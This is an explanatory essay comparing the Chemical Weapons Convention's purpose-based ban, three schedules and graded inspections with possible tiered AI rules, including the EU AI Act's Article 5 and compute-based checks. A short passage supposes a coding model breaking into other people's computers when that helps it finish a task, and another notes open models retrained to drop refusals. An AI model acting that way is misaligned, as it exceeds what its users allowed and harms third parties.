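# The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules and graded inspections as a model for tiered AI rules

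## The chemical treaty and the AI problem it is used to solve

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that forbids its members to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they own. Governments began signing it in 1993, and it entered into force on 29 April 1997. The treaty created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, to carry it out. At the last count it had 193 members, which it calls States Parties. Of the four countries that do not belong, Israel has signed but not ratified the treaty, while North Korea, Egypt and South Sudan have done neither, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference.

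The States Parties elect a 41-member Executive Council, and a Director-General runs the organisation from day to day (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Its staff, the Technical Secretariat, include about 100 inspectors. The paper compares five security agreements with AI in mind.

Those inspectors have had two main jobs. The first, watching members destroy the weapons they already had, is essentially over for declared stockpiles. The OPCW counts 72,304 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, all now destroyed, and the United States, the last member with a declared stockpile, finished in July 2023. The second job, which has no end date, is to check that the civilian chemical industry does not become a source of new weapons. By the end of August 2025, inspectors had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries. The comparison with AI rests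 mostly on this second job, because it concerns companies that make ordinary products and, in nearly every case, have no interest in making weapons.

### Dual use

Phosgene shows why the second job exists. It is a poisonous gas that damages the lungs, and armies used it extensively in the First World War. It caused the large majority of that war's deaths from chemical weapons, according to a State of Connecticut fact sheet. Today it is also a major industrial chemical used to make plastics and pesticides, according to *Phosgene*, a fact sheet from the CDC, the US public health agency. Specialists call such a substance "dual-use" because it has both peaceful and military uses, and the substance alone doesn't show which one is intended.

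Phosgene is a proven weapon that is also used to make everyday goods. Few governments with a chemical industry would have signed a treaty that banned it outright, but if the treaty had left it alone, any member could have stockpiled it and called it raw material. The OPCW's *What Is A Chemical Weapon?*, a fact sheet from 2000, explains that the definition of a chemical weapon had to be as comprehensive as possible, because so many commercial chemicals have military uses, without needlessly hindering legitimate chemistry.

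The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as one unless its holder intends it for a permitted use and holds a type and amount that fit that use. Article VI, *Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention*, gives every State Party the right to make, keep, trade and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes. It also requires each State Party to open certain chemicals and plants to verification, and requires the inspectorate to avoid "undue intrusion" in the process. A company can therefore legally produce phosgene by the tonne, but it should expect inspectors if it produces enough.

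How much inspection and paperwork a site faces depends on the chemicals it handles. The Convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 holds chemicals with little or no peaceful use, Schedule 2 holds chemicals with some legitimate uses but no large-scale commercial production, and Schedule 3 holds chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene. A fourth class, "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs), covers plants that make unlisted organic chemicals in bulk, because their equipment might be able to make something more dangerous. Duties are heaviest for Schedule 1 and generally get lighter through Schedules 2 and 3 to OCPFs.

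### Declarations and inspections

The industry regime starts with a declaration, a formal report from a government to the OPCW about the relevant chemicals and plants on its territory. Article VI requires the first within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for that country, and another every year after that. Because the duty falls on the state, each state needs a way to get the information from its companies. In Britain, a 1996 act of Parliament gives the government the legal power to collect it, and companies send their figures to a government office, the UK National Authority, as the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016) explains. That office compiles the national declaration and later escorts the inspectors.

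A routine inspection is a visit to a declared site to check whether the declaration is accurate, and it requires no suspicion of wrongdoing. The OPCW's 2014 fact sheet *Three Types of Inspections* calls these visits "cooperative events" in which the team does not take an investigative approach, and the procedure fits that description. The Secretariat picks a plant and gives the government notice. The team, usually two to four people, lands at an agreed airport, where officials check its equipment against an approved list. The team must reach the plant within 12 hours of landing. Company staff then give a briefing of up to three hours on the site and what it makes.

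That briefing matters because, according to the UK government, the inspectors arrive knowing little or nothing about the plant's manufacturing processes, which companies do not have to declare. After the briefing, the team tours the plant and goes through records. It must establish that the declared data are consistent, that the site is not making undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, and that nobody is diverting listed chemicals to a prohibited purpose. Before leaving, the inspectors discuss their preliminary findings with the managers and the national authority. The final report may contain only facts that bear on compliance, and the inspected government can attach its comments.

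In a challenge inspection, one State Party in effect accuses another and asks the OPCW to inspect a particular place, which need not be a declared site or even a chemical plant. The accused country cannot refuse. Only the Executive Council can stop the inspection, by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours of receiving the request. The inspectors can arrive 12 hours after the accused country learns of the inspection, and they may stay for up to 84 hours. The accused country may protect unrelated secrets, for example by covering displays or by limiting sample analysis to whether a listed chemical is present, but it must make a reasonable effort to show that it is complying.

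Challenge inspections were meant to cover what declarations leave out. According to the OPCW, no State Party had ever requested one as of October 2025. The OPCW can also investigate alleged chemical attacks, but under a separate procedure. The 4,891 industry inspections therefore all took place at sites that governments had declared. They are good evidence of how to check declared industry, but much weaker evidence of how to find a hidden plant.

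### What there is to check in AI

The AI models that worry governments are stored as very long lists of numbers, called weights. In training, developers start with weights that do nothing useful, run the model on enormous amounts of text, images or practice problems, and adjust the weights slightly after each batch so that the model does a little better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes.

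The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. A chip performing 10^15 operations every second would need more than 3,000 years to complete 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), and 20,000 such chips working together would need about two months. Training on that scale takes buildings full of specialised hardware and a power supply to match, which are hard to hide. The finished weights are a computer file, so they are much easier to hide. Anyone with a copy can run the model on far less hardware than its training took, and copying the file leaves the original in place.

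Most uses of AI are harmless, such as translating documents, sorting photographs, writing routine software and looking for tumours in scans. The worry is about a smaller set of systems that are capable enough to give an attacker serious help or to act in damaging ways their developers never intended. Wasil and colleagues note that at the UK AI Safety Summit in 2023, more than 20 countries, including the United States and China, recognised risks from deliberate misuse of advanced AI and from unintentional "misalignment", where a system doesn't behave as people want it to.

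Harmless and dangerous AI work use the same equipment. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) contrasts sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use, with a cluster of AI chips, which trains both medical models and cyberweapons. But sarin is one of the Convention's easier cases. A chip cluster is more like a phosgene plant, which is legal and useful but could also supply a weapon, and the Convention has dealt with such plants since 1997. The comparison is weaker when it comes to what an inspector can find on site. A sample will identify phosgene in any plant, even if it can't reveal what the owner means to do with it, whereas a chip looks the same whatever it is training.

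*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives the standard argument for inspection. Two states might each prefer that both hold back from some dangerous kind of AI, but still refuse to sign a treaty for fear that the other would cheat. If each can check on the other, a deal that neither would otherwise risk becomes possible. The report also explains why so many proposals focus on computing hardware. AI development needs data, algorithms and chips, and because chips are the physical asset, it is easier to place controls on them that another country can verify.

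But an inspector who sees enough to confirm that a data centre is obeying the rules may also see trade secrets or military work, which is one reason to make duties rise with risk. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and treat it as the central political obstacle to some of the agreements they study. Wasil and colleagues expect that the openness countries will accept in an AI agreement will be roughly proportional to the danger they perceive. A single rule for everyone would also be either too strict for a university laboratory or a company that sorts invoices, or too light to do anything about the few highly capable systems that prompted it. Inspectors who had to visit every developer would have little time for any of them. A tiered system could require reports from many developers and inspect only a few, with the dividing line drawn by training compute or some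 other measure.

### The comparison and the question

Several groups have looked to the Convention as an obvious working example. Wasil and colleagues made the OPCW one of their five case studies, alongside bodies and agreements for nuclear weapons, biological weapons and export controls. In April 2026 Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, which studies nuclear disarmament, ran a two-day research sprint on arms control and AI. About 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students took part, working from the centre's database of past agreements. The piece by Andersson Sundén and colleagues came out of the sprint and compares the OPCW directly with a possible AI inspectorate. The sprint also produced *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), on whether states actually write stronger checks for more dangerous weapons, and *Who Watches?* (Chennery,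 Rakhmatulla and colleagues), on which kind of body should do the inspecting.

The sprint pieces are short and exploratory, and their data describe whole treaties, so they are better suited to ranking the Convention against other agreements than to explaining how its tiers work. Harack and colleagues start instead with the agreements that states might want on AI, ask how anyone could verify each one, and use earlier arms control as precedent.

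Unlike the other precedents, the Convention combines a very broad ban with narrow, graded routine inspections. The ban covers any toxic chemical that someone intends as a weapon, listed or not, in any amount. Inspectors routinely visit only certain plants above certain sizes, and their powers vary by tier. Which parts of that combination carry over to AI, and which depended on chemistry or on the politics of 1992, when negotiators finished the text?

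A feature of the Convention may have worked because of chemistry, through some fact about molecules that has no equivalent in computing. Phosgene, for example, is the same compound in every country and every decade, so it can be put on a list. A tonne of it sits in one place and can't be copied like a file. A feature may also have worked because of politics, meaning what governments and companies were willing to accept at the time. The Cold War had just ended, and in Britain at least, the government consulted the chemical industry intensively before the treaty took effect. If a feature relied on chemistry, engineers may be able to build a substitute for AI, such as hardware that reports what a chip has been doing. If it worked because governments and companies were willing to admit inspectors, the people drafting AI rules need that willingness again, and better hardware can only make it easier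 to obtain.

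## A ban defined by purpose, not by a list

The Convention's ban depends on how Article II defines a chemical weapon. The term covers toxic chemicals and their precursors (the chemicals that react to make them), munitions and devices specifically designed to do harm by releasing a toxic chemical, and equipment specifically designed for use with such munitions. Any one of these is a chemical weapon by itself, so an empty shell built to carry nerve agent counts, as does a drum of the agent without a shell.

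The clause on chemicals is unusual. It treats every toxic chemical and precursor as a weapon, except those intended for permitted purposes, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". This rule is called the general-purpose criterion.

A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes. This covers almost anything that can poison someone, regardless of who made it or how. It excludes chemicals that harm only through blast or fire, and those that harm only plants. A precursor is any reactant that takes part at any stage in making a toxic chemical, so the term covers a large share of ordinary industrial chemicals.

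The permitted purposes fall into four groups:

- peaceful purposes, such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks
- military purposes that do not use toxicity as a method of warfare, such as fuelling a rocket with a poisonous propellant
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

According to *Senate Executive Report 104-33*, the US Senate's report on the treaty's ratification, the definition covers known, unknown and future toxic chemicals so that the ban applies to novel agents as well as traditional ones.

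The three schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*. They "identify chemicals for the application of verification measures", which means they determine what governments must declare and what inspectors check. A plastics plant can legally use phosgene, which is listed, and a chemical can be a weapon without being listed.

### Chlorine, tear gas and anaesthetics

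Chlorine is on none of the schedules. A plant that makes only chlorine isn't an OCPF either, because that class covers organic chemicals and chlorine contains no carbon. Such a plant therefore isn't subject to routine inspection.

On the evening of 1 October 2016, a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one cylinder of chlorine on the town of Kafr Zeita, about 300 metres from a hospital. The OPCW concluded in January 2026 that the gas injured 35 identified people and affected dozens more. Markings on the cylinder showed that it was made in 2001 to store chlorine. The gas and its container were ordinary industrial goods, and they became a chemical weapon without any change to the gas.

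The definition clearly covers this case, because dropping chlorine on a town serves no permitted purpose. In 2022 the OPCW found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used the cylinder as a weapon. Establishing who did it took four more years. The investigators went through more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data from 13 samples. They also investigated whether someone had staged the attack to discredit the government, and found nothing to support this. Syria gave them full access only after its government fell in December 2024. Their conclusion still rests on "reasonable grounds", and they have no authority to make a final finding that a country broke the Convention.

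Besides the Kafr Zeita attack, OPCW investigators and an earlier joint OPCW-UN body had between them attributed at least six other chlorine attacks from helicopters to Syrian government forces. One, at Douma in 2018, killed 43 civilians, according to UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*. The general-purpose criterion made these attacks clearly illegal, but it gave inspectors no way to anticipate them.

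The tear gas CS poses a different problem because using it on people is sometimes lawful. It is a riot control agent, an unscheduled chemical that quickly causes irritation or disabling effects that disappear soon after exposure ends. Police may use such agents, but a separate prohibition in Article I bars armies from using them as a method of warfare.

*Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents*, by Chayes, Meselson and Smith, argues that riot control agents fall within the general definition, even though that separate prohibition could suggest otherwise. Every riot control agent is also a toxic chemical, so the general-purpose criterion applies to it. If that is right, a country's stock of tear gas has to fit its policing needs, and an army couldn't build up a large reserve even if it promised never to fire it.

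On 20 September 2024, Ukrainian border guards near the front-line village of Illinka heard a drone and then something landing in their trench. The soldier who went to look found a grenade, and his eyes watered for about five minutes. Ukraine collected the grenade and some soil from beside it and asked the OPCW for help. That November, the OPCW reported that two laboratories, working separately, had found CS in both. In February 2025 it reported CS in further samples from the region, and its *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025) added a third finding in June.

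The findings cover what was in the samples and whether anyone could have tampered with them, but not which side dropped the grenades. Ukraine (2026) blames Russia and counts more than 12,500 incidents involving hazardous chemical munitions since the full-scale invasion began. Russia's mission to the OPCW told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that the reports had no real basis. Laboratory work could identify the chemical, but the evidence that it was used for warfare rather than riot control came from the location, a front-line trench.

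Law enforcement is a harder case because the Convention does not list the chemicals police may use. In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege at a Moscow theatre with an airborne drug that acts on the central nervous system, and 129 hostages died. The US State Department cited the deaths in 2021 when it welcomed a new OPCW decision on such drugs, according to the Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*. The United States also suspected some countries of passing off weapons research as work on police equipment.

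The OPCW's 2021 decision, *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals*, rests on the "types and quantities" test. Its scientific advisers had concluded that these drugs are not riot control agents, because their effects usually go beyond short-lived irritation. As aerosols they can also have a very low safety margin, because the drug spreads unevenly, people react to it differently, and police need it to work fast. Members therefore agreed that spraying such drugs is inconsistent with law enforcement, whatever the police intend. The decision does not affect other permitted uses, so hospitals can go on using anaesthetics. Members also asked the advisers to keep the science under review.

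The vote was 85 to 10. Slides by Dando (2020), from before the vote, set out both positions. Supporters said the decision would add no new obligations and would only clarify what members already understood the Convention to prohibit. Russia wanted to agree on definitions first, including that of "central nervous system-acting chemical". After the vote, its envoy complained to TASS that the decision doesn't specify which chemicals it bans, even though about 10,000 such substances are used in farming, pharmaceuticals and other fields. The complaint is partly fair, since police are entitled to know what they may buy. But a list of banned drugs would have left the next new drug legal, which is the problem the general-purpose criterion is meant to avoid.

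### Why the Convention has both a ban and lists

The argument for pairing a broad ban with narrow lists is that neither would work alone. If the Convention banned only the chemicals on its schedules, a government could legally develop a poison that wasn't listed. Adding a chemical to a list takes negotiation, and weapons developers who know the list can work around it. The Novichok nerve agents weren't on any schedule until 2020, but making them as weapons had been illegal under the broad ban since the Convention took effect.

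The Biological Weapons Convention of the 1970s also uses a purpose test, banning biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, as a US government analysis quotes it. The wording is close to the chemical treaty's, but the convention has no schedule of agents and no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years. This shows how little a purpose test can do when nobody has a routine way to check compliance. It doesn't prove that lists would have helped, since inspectors visiting declared sites might well have missed the programme too.

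It is also hard to see how routine inspections would work without lists. "Any toxic chemical" describes tens of thousands of products in factories, farms, hospitals and kitchens. The inspectorate has about 100 inspectors and relies on the schedules to decide which plants to visit and what to look for there. Because the ban also covers unlisted chemicals, a government that makes a chemical weapon from one still violates it, even if it passes inspection.

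In law, then, the purpose-based ban and the list-based inspections cover each other's gaps, but in practice they do so only partly. For example, the ban covers chlorine but the inspections don't, so other members have to rely on their own intelligence or on a challenge inspection, which none of them has ever requested. For unlisted chemicals, combining the ban with inspections mostly helps investigators say afterwards that a crime took place.

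Intent is hard to prove, and a government caught with a suspicious chemical will say that it is for pesticides. The "types and quantities" test addresses this problem because the exception fails when the type or amount of a chemical doesn't fit the stated purpose. An accuser therefore doesn't have to find a written order for an attack. Suppose a country holds 500 tonnes of phosgene and says it is for making plastics. Investigators can ask how much phosgene its plastics plants use in a year, where they are, and why the stock is at an army depot. If the plants use five tonnes a year, plastics production can't account for the stock.

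This turns a question about someone's state of mind into one about records and tonnages. It works well against the large stockpiles that armies kept in the twentieth century, but much less well when civilians use a chemical in enormous amounts and an attack needs little of it. A water company could own hundreds of cylinders like the one that fell on Kafr Zeita, so no comparison of amounts and purposes would have identified it beforehand.

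### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits certain practices outright, is probably the closest current AI law comes to a purpose-based ban. The 2024 text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, lists eight prohibitions, several of which depend on what a system is for. For example, it bans putting an AI system into service to predict from profiling alone whether a person will commit a crime. It also bans putting one into service to infer the emotions of employees or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons. The same emotion-reading software can therefore be legal in a clinic and illegal in an office, much as CS gas is legal for riot control but not as a method of warfare.

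Article 5, however, reverses the Convention's structure. It prohibits only the AI practices on its list, whereas Article II of the Convention treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless it meets the conditions of an exception. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which would be the most relevant to an arms control treaty.

Lawmakers have already had to add to the list in Article 5. Its first eight entries have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. None expressly covered systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. A scandal over such images from Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, led to a political deal on a new ban in March 2026, as The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*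 (2026) reported. In earlier comments published by the Council of the EU, Ireland had supported a new prohibition, while Finland had objected that new prohibitions would make the law less predictable and delay the other amendments. The resulting regulation added two entries, one on intimate images and one on child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), nearly nine months after the deal.

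A general-purpose criterion for AI would in theory have made the amendment unnecessary, but it is not clear how to word one. Article II begins with toxicity, a physical property that a laboratory can test for, and then turns to purpose. AI has no property that plays the same role, so AI law needs a substitute. A rule that prohibited every AI system unless its purpose was acceptable would cover spam filters and chess programs, and someone would have to list every acceptable purpose. A narrower rule could begin with systems capable of serious harm, but it would depend on how regulators measure capability.

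### Harm that nobody intended

The two cases differ most on accidents. A gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, but a leak like that wouldn't breach the Convention, because nobody meant the gas to hurt anyone. Other laws deal with industrial safety. The Convention can ignore accidents because it covers weapons, and a chemical becomes a weapon only when someone intends to use it as one.

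Much of the worry about AI concerns harm that nobody intended. A company might train a model to write software, sell it for that purpose, and then find that the model breaks into other people's computers when this helps it finish a task. The company's purpose was lawful throughout, so a rule based only on what the developer meant the system to do would not prevent the damage.

The Convention can address some unintended harm. The rescuers at the Moscow theatre presumably did not want to kill 129 hostages. The 2021 decision ruled that the drugs, sprayed as an aerosol, were the wrong type for the purpose because nobody could use them safely. AI rules could take the same approach. A regulator might find, for instance, that a certain kind of system is too unreliable to run a power grid unsupervised, without accusing anyone of bad intentions. The precedent is not encouraging about speed, though,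 because the decision came 19 years after the siege and the evidence included people who had already died.

Another repair is to ban outcomes, which Article 5 does in part. Its entries on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people apply to systems with the "objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour, where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. Under a recital to the Act, the company need not have intended the harm, but intent to distort behaviour may be impossible to assume where the cause was outside the company's control and not reasonably foreseeable. This is fair to companies, but it leaves a gap where AI developers are least certain, since the failures that worry people most may be ones nobody predicted. A ban on outcomes also applies only after a catastrophe has happened, unless someone can show in advance that one is likely.

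The 2026 amendment takes a third approach, based on what a system can do. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company may not market an image generator whose intended purpose is to make the prohibited images. Nor may it market one that lacks adequate safeguards if the system's design or capabilities make such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. The safeguards must reliably prevent the images, take foreseeable misuse into account and correct reported misuse. Organisations that use such a system break this rule only if they use it for the prohibited purpose.

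Makers are therefore tested on capability and precautions, and users on purpose. The Convention has no test like the one for makers that applies to industry. The factory that made the Kafr Zeita cylinder in 2001 broke no rule, however easy the cylinder was to misuse. Under a rule like the amendment's, it might have had to show that it took reasonable steps against misuse.

A flat ban on capability would go too far, as would a flat ban on phosgene, because both have legitimate uses. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps people fix them as well as exploit them. A ban that applies only when a capable model lacks safeguards avoids this problem, because a developer can keep the capability and add protection. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the amendment's preamble mentions filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, and using separate programs to screen requests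 and outputs.

AlgorithmWatch (2026), in comments written before the final text, warned that a ban could go too far. It argued that companies which take appropriate precautions should not be liable when someone else misuses their system or gets round its restrictions, and it was especially concerned about open-source developers. The final wording partly addresses this, since adequate safeguards keep a product legal when making the images isn't its purpose. Openly published models remain difficult because anyone with the weights can retrain them to drop their refusals. How the ban treats them will depend largely on how much retraining counts as "significant technical modification".

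It isn't clear how far this approach would extend beyond images. The word "reproducible" suits an image generator because a regulator can type in requests, see what comes out, and repeat the test the next day. The rule would be much harder to apply to an AI system that behaves well in a thousand tests and badly in the next. Timing is also a problem, because Article 5 applies when someone sells a system, puts it into service or uses it, whereas the Convention also bans developing, producing and stockpiling weapons. A dangerous model that exists only inside a laboratory could still be stolen, and a rule about products on the market would come too late to prevent that.

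### What "types and quantities" could mean for computing power

A rule could apply earlier if it covered computing power, since developers need the chips before they have the model. A government could require anyone with a large cluster of AI chips to state what the cluster is for, and then check whether the type and number of chips fit that purpose.

The 20,000 chips in the earlier example each perform 10^15 operations a second, so the whole cluster performs 2 × 10^19. Suppose the owner says the cluster is for training models to read medical scans, and that the largest model needs 10^22 operations. The cluster would finish training that model in 500 seconds, or a little over eight minutes. A hundred such models a year would keep it busy for about 14 hours. As with the phosgene at the army depot, the stated purpose can't explain the stock, and an inspector could reasonably ask what the chips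 do for the rest of the year.

The type of equipment would also be evidence of its purpose. A large training run needs very fast connections between thousands of chips so that they can work on one model together. A company that says it only runs finished models for customers would generally need fewer chips connected this way, so a surplus would need an explanation.

The test would fail where the chemical one does, when legitimate demand is enormous. A company with a popular chatbot can use almost any number of chips. A cloud company rents its chips to others, so its purpose is whatever its customers want to do, and an inspector would have to check each customer's purpose separately. Chemical inspectors also have more evidence, because a plant that consumes 50 tonnes of a raw material should have a matching amount of product, while a finished calculation may leave only logs kept by the owner.

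Quantity hardly applies to model weights, since one copy can quickly become a thousand. An inspector could still ask about type, such as why a company that answers customer complaints has a model trained heavily on virology. But the largest developers' general-purpose models would easily pass that test, because their stated purpose is to be good at nearly everything. For those developers, a rule may have to impose duties based on scale, whatever the purpose, as a compute threshold does.

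## How chemicals were sorted into three schedules

Since the ban itself needs no list, the schedules only decide how closely governments and inspectors watch a chemical in peacetime. The guidelines for placing one are in the Convention's Annex on Chemicals, which the OPCW publishes in full. Each schedule has a part A for toxic chemicals and a part B for precursors. Side by side, the criteria look like this:

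| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History as a weapon | Someone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as one | No such criterion | Someone has produced, stockpiled or used it as one |
| Danger to the treaty's purpose | "High risk" | "Significant risk" | "Risk" |
| Toxicity and other properties | "Would" enable use as a weapon | "Could" enable it | "Might" enable it |
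| Structure | Close to that of a toxic chemical on Schedule 1, with comparable properties | No such criterion | No such criterion |
| Role as a precursor | Goes into the final single stage of making a Schedule 1 toxic chemical | Goes into a final-stage reaction for, or is important in making, a chemical on Schedule 1 or 2A | Is important in making a chemical on Schedule 1 or 2B |
| Peaceful use | Little or none | No large commercial production | Possibly large commercial production |

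Governments "shall" take these criteria into account, but the annex does not weight them or specify how many a chemical must meet. None of the criteria contains a number. The three toxicity criteria differ by one verb, and two chemists could reasonably disagree about whether a compound's properties "could" or only "might" make it a weapon.

### Danger and commerce

Every row measures how dangerous a chemical is, except the last, which measures how much it is needed for civil uses. Bernauer's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), a guide to the talks from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, set out the draft lists in the same way, with one column for risk and another for civil use.

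The schedules depend on both how dangerous a chemical is and how much industry uses it. Sorting by danger alone would put phosgene in Schedule 1 with sarin. Countries may make Schedule 1 chemicals only in small amounts, for research, medicine or protection, so the plastics industry would lose a raw material. Sorting by commercial use alone would group dangerous chemicals with the many harmless ones that also have tiny markets. Among dangerous chemicals, controlling one with a small market costs industry less, and finding a stock of it is more informative because the holder has fewer ordinary reasons to have it.

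Some chemicals score high on both scales, and their schedule usually depends on how much industry uses them. A history as a weapon counts towards both Schedule 1 and Schedule 3, so it can't settle which of the two a chemical belongs on. Bernauer explains that even an important precursor might have to go on Schedule 3 if industry made enormous quantities of it, because inspecting every plant under the Schedule 2 rules would strain the new organisation or interfere too much with legitimate work. The schedule numbers therefore don't rank chemicals by how deadly they are. Phosgene is on Schedule 3, which has the lightest controls, despite its record as a weapon in the First World War.

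### Easy and awkward placements

Sarin is easy to classify. Armies have stockpiled and used it, and it has no civilian market to protect, so it belongs in Schedule 1 on both scales.

Thiodiglycol is on Schedule 2 because it is a precursor of sulfur mustard (mustard gas). Manufacturers also use it in water-based inks, dyes and plastics, according to the OPCW's *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024), a visual guide for diplomats. It was less obvious that its market was small enough for Schedule 2. Bernauer describes civilian production as considerable, and a footnote in the 1989 draft records a view that thiodiglycol belonged on Schedule 3. Two research groups, Pugwash and SIPRI, were then surveying world production to find out whether inspecting it was practical.

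A single weapon can involve chemicals on all three schedules. For mustard gas, the OPCW's chart *Scheduled Chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* puts the agent itself on Schedule 1, thiodiglycol on Schedule 2 and a more widely traded chemical on Schedule 3. Chemicals further from the finished weapon tend to have more innocent uses, so ranking them by closeness to the weapon or by number of innocent uses often gives the same order. Phosgene is an exception because it is both a finished weapon and a bulk commodity.

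Ricin and saxitoxin are harder to place because they occur naturally, ricin in castor beans and saxitoxin in algae. The guidelines classify chemicals by use rather than origin, so both poisons are on Schedule 1. Some medical use doesn't keep a chemical off the list either. Schedule 1 includes the nitrogen mustards, one of which doctors used against cancer, so the negotiators allowed limited production for medicine.

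The argument over the two toxins was mostly about law. The August 1989 draft put both names in square brackets, which mark text that not all negotiators have accepted. One view was that the Biological Weapons Convention already covered toxins, so the chemical treaty should leave them out. Another was that a toxin is a toxic chemical, so it belonged in the treaty automatically. A third was that the two should be treated only as examples.

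A third toxin, botulinum, was on the draft Schedule 2 until June 1992. Some delegations wanted to keep it there because the biological treaty had no inspection system. It was removed, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), because most others felt that the two toxins on Schedule 1, ricin and saxitoxin, were enough to show that the treaty covered toxins. Those two are therefore listed partly to represent a class, and not only for their toxicity, since botulinum toxin is among the most poisonous substances known and was still left off.

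BZ is a drug that incapacitates people by acting on the central nervous system. Ian Kenyon, writing in The CBW Conventions Bulletin (2000), noted that it had been made into weapons and stockpiled, though there was no conclusive evidence of its use in battle. That history meets the first criterion for Schedule 1, and the 1989 draft listed BZ there. The negotiators eventually put it on Schedule 2 with an asterisk, which gives it much lower thresholds for declaration and inspection than other chemicals on that schedule and in effect creates a small extra tier for one chemical. The 1992 note says that the asterisk reflects BZ's particular risk, but the only reason it gives for putting BZ on Schedule 2 is that support for doing so was "prevailing".

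### Entries that cover whole families

Many entries on Schedules 1 and 2 are formulas that each cover a family of related chemicals. The first entry on Schedule 1, which includes sarin, fixes the core of the molecule and leaves two positions open. One position can hold any of four small groups of carbon and hydrogen atoms. The other can hold any such group with up to ten carbon atoms, in a chain or a ring. Counting only the chains, branched and unbranched, the second position has 879 possibilities, so the entry covers 3,516 chemicals. Probably nobody has ever made most of them.

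If the schedule entry had named only sarin, a government could have swapped one small chemical group for another and made a slightly different nerve agent with a different name. The ban would still have applied, but no plant would have had to declare the substitute. The entry uses a formula instead, so the substitute is already on the list. The OPCW's scientific advisers have likewise warned against relying only on registry numbers, the codes that identify individual compounds, because a chemical can be on a schedule even if its number isn't printed there.

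This works because molecules with nearly the same structure often behave in nearly the same way, though the drafters argued about the exceptions. Guidelines from 1987 would have let a similar structure count towards Schedule 1, and a footnote recorded the objection that similarity alone was not enough. The final text's criterion combines a closely related structure with properties that are comparable, or "can be expected" to be, so a chemical can qualify on predicted properties before anyone has tested it.

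Defining chemicals by family also covers some that nobody meant to control. The *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms* from India's national authority, the NACWC, list six families among the Schedule 2 precursors. One covers nearly every compound with a particular kind of bond between phosphorus and carbon, including a precursor used in flame retardants, and the annex had to exempt the pesticide fonofos by name. Another has two open positions with four possible groups for each, which gives ten combinations, two of them exempt. The 1989 draft suggests why those two were exempted. Its footnotes proposed narrowing this family because industry made large amounts of some of its members.

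Each of the 17 entries on Schedule 3 names a single chemical. That makes sense for chemicals made in bulk, because listing a whole family could bring hundreds of ordinary factories under the rules.

A formula covers only chemicals that share the core structure it describes. The Novichok agents, which were unlisted until 2020, had different structures from the nerve agents the drafters had in mind. Listing chemicals by family prevents anyone from evading the schedules with a small change to a molecule, but a large enough change still works until the members amend the list.

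### From Sweden's three groups to a fourth schedule

The negotiations took place in Geneva at the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum that works by consensus. In April 1984 the US vice president, George Bush, presented a draft treaty there. The Soviet Union dismissed it immediately, but it became the basis for the talks, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Delegates called the resulting document the "rolling text" because they revised it as they reached agreement, keeping disputed passages in brackets and footnotes.

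The idea of tiers came from Sweden, which proposed in 1985 that chemicals be sorted into three groups, each with its own rules, based on whether a chemical had already been used as a weapon or how likely it was to be. The conference's chemical weapons committee took up the approach the following year, and the groups became the three schedules.

A fourth list, proposed the same year, was much harder to agree on. It would cover "super-toxic lethal chemicals" that no one was using as weapons. The draft defined these by a median lethal dose, the dose that kills half the animals in a test, of no more than half a milligram per kilogram of body weight when injected under the skin. Supporters wanted the list partly because some of these chemicals might later become weapons. They also argued that a plant handling them would already have the safety systems and other equipment for making nerve agents,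 so declaring the chemicals would reveal the plants.

Western chemical companies objected that many of these substances were in pharmaceutical research laboratories, which held valuable secrets, and that the proposed inspections were almost as intrusive as those for Schedule 2. Another objection was practical, since perhaps thousands of compounds would qualify and nobody knew the exact toxicity of many of them. Italy argued that toxicity was a weak guide to military use, because a weapon also has to be cheap, easy to produce and physically suitable.

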